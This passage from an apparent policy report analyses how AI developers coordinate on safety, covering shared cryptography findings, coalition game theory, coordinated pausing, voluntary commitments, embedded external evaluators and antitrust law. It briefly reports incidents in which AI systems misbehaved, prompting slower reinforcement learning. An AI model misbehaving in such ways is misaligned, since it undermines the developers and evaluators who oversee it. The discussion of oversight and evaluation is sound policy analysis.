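In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they found while testing unreleased models have always existed in the mathematics behind some of today's cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

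*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the companies told the US government, the National Security Agency (NSA) briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. That agency's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid". Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company was briefed too. Everyone else has to act without the findings, the methods or the exact dates of discovery.

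On 2 December, the NSA called for national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged other organisations to move faster too. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Prince advised these organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. These methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments. An organisation can therefore list the systems that use them, ask its suppliers for post-quantum versions and replace the most important systems first.

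The window formula shows why the companies kept their methods secret. Publishing them immediately would make T zero, and no defender would finish in time. But secrecy helps some organisations more than others. Suppose the companies never publish and adversaries need two years on average to make the same discovery (a = 0.5). A company that needs six months on average to replace its cryptography (m = 2) has an 80% chance of finishing first, while a hospital that needs four years (m = 0.25) has a 33% chance.

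Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They know what they are protecting against and have the staff to do the work. A hospital probably depends on suppliers, and it has to decide how urgent the work is without seeing the evidence. Replacing its cryptography would also not protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already recorded.

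According to Digg, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They cited an article by the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

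Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser's argument. If a foreign laboratory can do the same, a pause in the United States would leave defenders with less warning. It could also delay tests of the new cryptography, which people come to trust as it survives repeated attempts to break it. The best argument for a pause is that it would leave fewer secrets to steal. That could protect outsiders if adversaries were more likely to steal an attack than to discover one, but defenders would still have to replace the cryptography the companies have already found to be weak.

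The companies chose to continue testing. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. These safeguards could create the same difficulty that Hugging Face faced, because a university researcher testing a system's security may ask the same questions as someone trying to break it.

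## Whether the members keep to their agreement

A hospital that is still replacing its cryptography benefits from Anthropic and OpenAI's secrecy only while both companies maintain it, and neither has promised the other that it will. Much of the theory about such arrangements comes from environmental treaties, because no court can force a country to stay in one. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1994), analyzes when a treaty would last without a court to enforce it. In his analysis, a coalition is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no non-member would gain by joining.

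### An agreement among four of six

Suppose the earlier invented example has six developers instead of four. A developer that withholds its model gives up $8 million in revenue, saves itself $1 million in costs and saves each of the other five $3 million. Members of a coalition decide together whether to release their models. Non-members release theirs, because withholding would lose them $8 million in revenue and save them only $1 million.

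As before, a coalition of three would not withhold (7 against 8), but a coalition of four would (10 against 8).

| Members of the coalition | Result for each member | Result for each non-member |
|---|---|---|
| None (all six release) | – | −8 |
| 4 | −6 | +4 |
| 5 | −3 | +7 |
| 6 | 0 | – |

With no agreement, each developer earns 8, loses 1 from its own release and loses 15 from the other five developers' releases, which leaves it at −8. A member of the four-developer coalition loses only 6, from the two non-members' releases, so it is 2 better off. No member leaves, because if one did, the other three would no longer have a reason to withhold, all six would release, and it would be back at −8.

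A fifth developer has no reason to join. The agreement raises it from −8 to 4 if it stays out, and it would fall to −3 if it joined. An agreement among five would not last, because any member could leave and rise from −3 to 4 while the other four carried on. The six would do best as a group if they all withheld, but each would then gain 7 by being the only one not to withhold.

A stable agreement may still do little for outsiders. Two of the six developers release their models, and if these are good substitutes for the four models the members withhold, criminals lose almost nothing.

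### Why success invites free-riding

Each member's restraint is worth 3 to a developer outside the agreement, so outsiders do better as more developers join. The example probably understates the temptation to publish because it fixes revenue at 8, but a developer that publishes when nobody else does may win most of the users the others turned away.

The four members stay only because each believes that its exit would end the agreement. If three of them instead cared enough about the public to withhold regardless of what the fourth did, the fourth could leave and raise its payoff from −6 to 1. Concern for the public therefore makes the three more reliable but also easier to exploit.

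Barrett found that an agreement can keep many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. The same pattern appears in the example if we change how much a release harms other developers.

| Cost of a release to each other developer | Members in the stable agreement | Gain to each developer if all six withheld | Share of that total gain the stable agreement achieves |
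|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 33 | 33% |

When a release causes each of the other developers a loss of 8, two members already have enough reason to withhold, so the other four can free-ride on them. If the loss is only 1.5, the agreement collapses unless all six take part. This prevents free-riding, but there is hardly anything to gain from the agreement.

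These figures are based on a single decision, whereas real rivals deal with each other for years and can punish a company that cheats, if they notice. Anyone can see that a company has published a model's weights, but a company could secretly break a promise to slow its development.

Suppose the same figures applied every year to an agreement among four developers to slow down. A developer that cheated secretly would gain 7 a year until the others noticed and the agreement collapsed, then lose 2 a year from then on. If the agreement would otherwise have lasted ten years, the cheater gains overall if it stays hidden for more than about 27 months. If the agreement would have lasted two years, five or six months is enough. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) likewise warns that very rapid progress would make development more like a game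 with only one round, which weakens the reasons to cooperate.

### What makes cooperation worth the risk

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five conditions that make a developer more willing to cooperate:

1. It trusts its rivals to cooperate too.
2. It gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
3. It loses little if it cooperates and a rival does not.
4. It gains little by failing to cooperate when others do.
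5. It loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

Trust alone is useless in the earlier race between two developers, where working fast always paid more. Now suppose that fines and lost customers cut the reward for being the only fast developer from 8 to 5. The other payoffs stay the same (6 each if both work slowly, 3 each if both work fast, and 1 for working slowly alone). If p is the chance that the rival works slowly, working slowly is the better choice when:

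6p + 1(1 − p) > 5p + 3(1 − p)

This is true when p is above 67%. If a developer that was the only one working slowly also earned 2.5 instead of 1, perhaps because large customers preferred careful suppliers, a p of just over 33% would be enough. Penalties and rewards can therefore make up for a large lack of trust.

Askell and colleagues suggest joint safety research, more outside scrutiny, correcting developers' false beliefs about each other, and incentives such as early access to the newest computing power. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but accept that it may not. They admit that their model treats cooperation as all or nothing, while a real agreement may be too unclear to have a "bright line" between keeping and breaking it.

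### Pausing when a test fails

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) tried to draw such a line in *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme built around tests for dangerous capabilities. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
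4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

Step 3, the joint pause, does most to keep developers in the scheme. A developer that pauses alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, so it has a reason not to look too hard for danger. If everyone pauses, it loses much less by reporting a failed test. But each developer then also has to pause for the others' false alarms. If six developers each run a test with an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, which would stop them all.

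Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, including three that companies could set up themselves.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer ignores the pressure or hides the failed test |
| Contract | The developers have agreed to pause under stated conditions | Nobody notices a breach, or nobody wants to act on it |
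| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all agree to pause if any fails | The auditor is too lenient, or its mistakes affect everyone |

In a fourth version, the law requires developers to test and pause. The other three leave non-members free to continue, and each raises its own questions under competition law.

OpenAI and Anthropic have done something a little like the voluntary version. After a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, both companies reported slowing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). But they slowed down separately, so neither could count on the other to continue.

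### Promises made to governments

AI companies made two large sets of voluntary promises before the White House accord, and outside researchers have checked whether the companies kept them. The companies made the first set to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

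The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A company may guard its weights well but, for good security reasons, say little about how. The commitment also fits some signatories poorly because they develop few models of their own.

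The wording made some promises difficult to break. In July 2023, the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than anything the industry had yet released. A company could therefore have released a model as good as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best available model, without having to meet any of the commitments. The White House also didn't set up a system to monitor the companies.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked highest, each scoring at least 60%. Membership may encourage companies to keep their word. But the Forum admits only developers with a strong commitment to safety, so companies that already did more, or published more, may have been more likely to join.

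The second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), 20 companies promised to set limits on severe risks and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay within those limits. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025.

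Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had broken a clear promise by not publishing one.

The promise not to build an intolerably dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company decides what is intolerable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They also found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

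Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its summit promises, described its own framework as "a living document". Revisions are sensible when the technology changes quickly, but they allow a company to loosen a limit before reaching it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks, and notes that Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission such reviews. These reviews can find breaches of a framework, but they can't strengthen its limits if those are weak.

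### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than breaking it in secret, but in both cases people who were relying on the pause can no longer count on it.

In the six-developer example, a selfish developer would never make such a promise, because it would lose 8 and save 1 by withholding alone. The five others would benefit and carry on releasing. By 4 June, Anthropic was asking for restraint that others would share. Axios reported that it was the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic might have made this call because it would stop if its rivals did, or because it preferred a condition that it never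 expected to be met.

In a statement on 18 November organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November.

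Twelve days after the statement appeared, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one. That commitment covers much less than the old one, but an evaluator with access to the company's records could easily tell whether Anthropic had kept it.

Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is almost impossible to check, because it depends on what the company believes. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which is some reason to take him seriously. OpenAI made a similarly loose promise in 2018, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) before it did. OpenAI could keep competing forever by deciding that its rivals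 were not close enough or not careful enough.

People can also disagree about whether a company has reached a written threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Members of a coalition that had agreed to pause at such a threshold could end up arguing about whether to start a pause.

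### Evaluators inside the companies

Rivals and the public can see when a company publishes weights, but they need someone inside the company to tell them whether it is keeping a promise about training or testing. Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators inside a company can follow its decisions, talk to employees and check that it keeps its safety commitments.

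But Accenture depends on Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet.

METR followed in October. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its results. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

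The arrangement soon showed that an evaluator can learn much that the public may not see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. Removing it may protect the public as well as Anthropic's lead, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, though METR kept the right to tell them so.

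On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. Apollo and Transluce have published detailed terms.

| Developer and evaluator | Access | Limits on what the evaluator can publish |
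|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can remove non-public information |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, data and staff, for six people over four months | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed and must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI can ask for non-public information to be removed, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

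Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, a safety research group, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Nightingale's researchers warned that these limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

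OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. The terms include some protection for the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limitations an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

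Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI committed to much less under the accord, so it could comply while giving evaluators far less access than an employee has. The pledge is specific enough that one can tell OpenAI has not yet fulfilled it. The company may still do so, since it and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

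METR has now agreed to assess both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is close to the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett described. But neither company has publicly agreed to pause if METR finds a danger at the other, and confidentiality could make it hard for METR to tell one company what it learned at the other.

Cotra worries that the industry is discussing how to verify and audit safety before companies have made claims that anyone could clearly prove true or false. If a company promised to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, an evaluator could check the dates, but even an evaluator with full access would be unsure what to look for if the promise were to develop AI responsibly.

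## How competition law treats a safety agreement between rivals

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, is the main existing test of whether an agreement between rivals harms people outside it. If two developers promise each other to wait 60 days before using a new model, an evaluator can check that they waited, but a lawyer can also use the promise to prove that rivals agreed not to compete.

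Competition law protects some people outside an agreement much better than others. Legislators wrote it mainly to protect customers, who may pay more or lose a product because of a restriction. Courts have much less room to consider the harm a restriction prevents, such as harm to patients when a ransomware attack shuts down their hospital.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a baker who promises a loaf to one customer can't sell it to another. American courts therefore punish only unreasonable restraints, and they use two methods to identify them.

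Under the rule of reason, a court asks in each case how much power the companies have in their market, then weighs the harm to competition against any benefits to competition, such as a better product. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, or automatically, because experience shows that they nearly always do harm. In those cases, the plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed, and the companies cannot defend it by showing that they had good reasons.

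Price-fixing is the best-known kind of agreement that is automatically illegal. An agreement to limit output is another, because customers bid up the price of whatever is left. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn both "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited the number of football games that colleges could sell to television. The Court did not condemn the limits automatically, because colleges can't hold a sporting competition without agreeing on some rules. It used the rule of reason and still struck down the limits, which had raised prices and reduced the number of games on television. AI developers would find it harder to avoid automatic condemnation, because each can build and sell a model without the others' cooperation.

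### The engineers who argued for safety

The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that engineers who won work with low bids would cut corners and produce dangerous buildings. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether low bids were dangerous. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so an industry could not escape the law by arguing that competition was bad for the public.

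Developers who want a joint slowdown make a similar argument, that competition makes them hurry, which endangers people. In the invented example, withholding a model prevented harm worth 40 and removed benefits worth 25, so outsiders gained 15. A court that followed the engineers' case would count the lost benefits but not the prevented harm.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some chance of a different result for AI. A court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that followed a failed test, because the risks could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. Companies would have a stronger case if they could show a benefit to their own customers. A common safety test, for example, could help customers compare models and so improve competition, but it is difficult to make that argument for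 an agreement to stop building them.

### From separate decisions to a joint pause

The legal risk depends on how firmly rivals commit themselves. Felstead's analysis suggests the following order, from the safest arrangement to the most dangerous.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides separately | Low | Section 1 requires an agreement, and there is none |
| Developers share safety information | Depends on the information | They have not agreed to limit output, but could use the information to coordinate |
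| A shared auditor tests models and triggers pauses | Higher | One developer's failed test stops another's work |
| Developers formally agree to pause together | Highest | Rivals promise each other to supply less, so a court may condemn the agreement automatically |

Rivals that restrict their models in similar ways are fairly safe under competition law if each decides independently, because a plaintiff would have to show more than similar behaviour. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI each limited a model with powerful hacking abilities in April, and they needed no agreement to do it.

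The information rivals share can range from news of a jailbreak, which helps a rival fix its product, to a planned release date, which could help a rival decide how long to delay its own release. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on public release. He suggests they may have feared that testing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. If so, the law discouraged the tests that would have been most useful to outsiders, because a developer can still fix or withhold an unreleased model.

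Under the auditor-run scheme, each developer signs a contract only with the auditor. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, but together the contracts still commit rivals to stop when one developer fails. METR's current work at Anthropic and OpenAI carries less competition-law risk because it involves no joint pause.

Even a promise that one company makes alone can lead to an agreement. In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to accept its help. The two companies would then have agreed that one of them would leave the race.

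Developers will trust a joint pause only if it includes firm commitments, a duty to report failed tests, inspections and some penalty for cheating. Felstead observes that these features also prove that an agreement exists and show its terms. Better drafting can't easily solve this problem, because making the promises vaguer to reduce the legal risk would leave both the developers and the public unable to rely on them.

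Customers who win an antitrust case receive treble damages, or three times what they lost. Suppose an unlawful pause made subscriptions worth $24 less to each of 10 million people. Their loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million, and they could collect all of it from any one of the companies. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government decides not to. A cautious company might therefore refuse to join an agreement that it could probably defend.

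### The lawsuit against four developers

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. The plaintiffs want treble damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

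*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint has no leaked messages or informer, which cartel cases often depend on.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer. In it, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to the complaint, the request for a waiver shows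 that the companies knew they were coordinating, and going ahead without one shows intent.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own and to ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They do not say that the safety concerns are false, but they object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety, so both sides claim to be protecting the public from the same danger.

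The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. The other three executives welcomed Amodei's essay but did not publicly commit to his limits on the rate of progress. A request for a waiver is also weak evidence of guilt, because a careful company would ask for one before deciding what to do.

The weeks of joint work are better evidence, because they show that the companies were in contact. But the standards body that the three laboratories are planning would support testing and accredit auditors, and neither task limits output. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model does little for their case if Anthropic made it alone, because they accept that a company may delay a model on its own.

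News organisations had reported no ruling in the case by early December. If the judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which might show whether the companies promised each other more in private than in public.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked for a waiver that covered conversations, which could let developers compare the results of safety tests. Law360 reports a much larger request, in which AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Under that exemption, developers could limit what customers can buy.

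Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said in September that "there is no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law.

Andrew Ferguson was almost as hostile. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. On 15 September, he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He described this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration's "moat-digging" comment followed in October.

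Ferguson's concern about the combination is reasonable. If leading companies agreed to sell less, a newcomer could normally take the customers they turned away. Regulation that kept newcomers out would protect the agreement and the extra revenue its members earn. But the argument is weaker against a request that covers only the exchange of safety information, since members would still have to compete for customers.

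Other officials have left more room for cooperation. In September, a top US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

The agencies are also revising their general advice on collaboration between competitors. In December 2024, they withdrew their guidelines from 2000, which set out "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The commission and the Justice Department have since opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. The agencies were still working on the revision in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

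In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' anonymous answers to questions about agreements between AI companies to slow or coordinate new releases. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One accepted that existing law might discourage useful cooperation but thought a standards organisation could work within it. Another preferred regulation because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

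The experts' most common answer was that companies needed guidance instead of an exemption. One expert argued that officials can correct or withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law. The same expert did not want agencies to weigh safety against lost competition, partly because the engineers' case may forbid it and partly because agencies might then weigh other social goals too. The experts were a selected panel, so their answers don't show what antitrust lawyers generally think.

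Some lawyers believe that developers already have enough freedom. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured an existing route, the Justice Department's business review letter.

But neither guidance nor a letter would stop a case like *Buist*. Both show companies how federal officials see an agreement, but consumers and state governments can still sue, and the judge can disagree with the officials.

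### When European law counts other people's benefits

European law has more room for the public benefits of an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Article 101(3) makes an exception for an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
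2. It gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It contains only restrictions that are necessary for that benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

The second condition is especially hard for a safety agreement to meet, because many of the people the agreement protects are not the developers' customers. The European Commission took a generous view in a 1999 case about washing machines. Nearly all of Europe's manufacturers had agreed, through their trade association CECED, to stop making and importing the least efficient machines. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by reducing customers' choice and probably raising some prices.

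The Commission approved the agreement anyway, for a limited period. Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months. The Commission also estimated that the reduction in pollution was worth more than seven times the extra cost of the machines to society. It added that this benefit would have been enough to justify approval even if individual buyers had saved nothing.

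The decision is a useful precedent for AI developers because it counted a benefit to people who might never buy a new washing machine. But the manufacturers still competed on price, design and performance, including efficiency above the minimum. A joint pause in AI development would suspend competition over the models' abilities, a large part of how developers compete, so the pause could fail the fourth condition.

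The Dutch competition authority also weighed public benefits in the 2013 coal-plant case, but decided that higher electricity prices would cost more than the cleaner air was worth. Almost everyone in the Netherlands used electricity, so largely the same people would have paid the higher prices and breathed the cleaner air. The authority could therefore reject the agreement without excluding benefits to people who weren't customers.

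The Dutch government later closed the plants through stricter legal requirements for efficiency, so the companies no longer needed an agreement. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution for AI would be a similar law requiring developers to stop at a specified danger level, but considers such a law unlikely in the near term.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are narrower than its washing-machine decision. They let companies count benefits to wider society only if customers in the affected market share in them and the benefits make up for those customers' losses. One of the Commission's examples is clothing made from cotton grown with fewer chemicals. People who live near the fields benefit, but most of them don't buy the clothes, so their benefit probably doesn't count.

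Suppose again that withholding a model prevents 40 of harm but causes the developers' customers a loss of 25. Under the 2023 approach, those customers receive a fair share only if they would have suffered at least 25 of the 40, or 62.5% of the harm. If the restriction also made them pay 10 more, they would need to have been spared at least 35, or 87.5%.

| Approach | Prevented harm that counts | Is it enough to cover a cost of 25? |
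|---|---|---|
| United States, following the engineers' case | 0 | No |
| European guidelines, if customers would suffer half of the harm | 20 | No |
| European guidelines, if customers would suffer 80% of the harm | 32 | Yes |
| Washing-machine decision | 40 | Yes |

The value of k depends on the danger. Many businesses that buy AI models are also possible victims of a cyberattack, so they might share in much of the benefit. But a village whose clinic has never bought a model could be in the same position as the people near the cotton fields. Companies also can't be sure that the Commission would apply the same reasoning to AI safety, because it wrote this part of its guidelines for environmental and social goals.

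### Safe harbours and the people outside them

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from some or all legal risk if they meet certain conditions. Felstead discusses several ways to create one without a general exemption from antitrust law.

| Proposal | Protection for companies | What could still go wrong for them |
|---|---|---|
| New federal guidelines | Officials explain which collaborations they would judge case by case | Consumers or states could sue |
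| Business review letter | The Justice Department gives its view of one plan | Consumers or states could sue |
| Wider protection for joint research | Courts use the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs receive only their actual losses | A court could still find the agreement illegal |
| Exemption for sharing safety information | Antitrust law does not apply to the information covered | Companies would have no protection for a joint pause |

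The research proposal would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protects some joint research but excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would let the Act cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent and temporary process that others could review. In the example with 10 million subscribers, this would cut the possible award from $720 million to $240 million. Companies would have less to fear from an honest mistake, but customers could still recover their losses.

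The information proposal copies an exemption that Congress created for cybersecurity in 2015. It would suit the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks and security flaws. It would also be less dangerous to outsiders than an exemption for joint pauses, because sharing a warning doesn't require anyone to withdraw a product.

All these proposals were designed to make cooperation easier, so outsiders need protection from cooperation that goes too far. The most important protection is a narrow scope. A safe harbour could cover a specific danger, such as a model's ability to help someone make a virus, while excluding prices, customers and general progress in reasoning. The bill introduced in July takes this approach by listing the security risks it covers. A company could then warn its rivals that a model had failed a test without discussing when it planned to release the next one.

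The terms should also be public. Companies that want full protection under the existing research law must notify the government, which publishes a notice naming them and describing the project's aims. A similar notice would be possible even if the subject of an agreement were secret. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish any promises they made to each other about their cryptography findings without revealing the findings.

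Someone outside the industry also has to be able to reject or end an agreement. A North Carolina dental board, made up largely of practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening and claimed immunity from antitrust law because it was a state agency. In 2015, the Supreme Court rejected that claim because the dentists had an interest in the market and the state had not actively supervised them.

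The July bill would require developers to notify the Justice Department of a joint delay, but this does little for outsiders unless officials also examine the plan. The department's lawyers understand markets better than they understand viruses or computer attacks, so they would need independent technical advice. They would also need to hear from hospitals, open-model developers and others whom the delay would harm.

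This takes time, and a developer may discover a danger that can't wait. A law could let companies hold back a model immediately for a few weeks while officials reviewed the decision. If the companies then failed to justify the restriction, their protection would end.

Any longer restriction needs an end date because outsiders who gain from it at first can lose from it once substitutes appear, and in hacking, substitutes have recently appeared within months. With a six-month limit, the companies would have to show that the restriction still prevented enough harm before they could renew it.

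## What earlier joint restraints did to people outside them

Other groups agreed to hold back something dangerous before AI developers did. Physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940, and cryptographers let a spy agency read their papers in the 1980s. Technology companies kept two flaws in computer processors secret in 2017, and many companies that make DNA to order have screened their customers since 2009. For each case, we can ask who joined the agreement, what they withheld, whether outsiders could get it another way, and who gained or lost.

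### The physicists who stopped publishing

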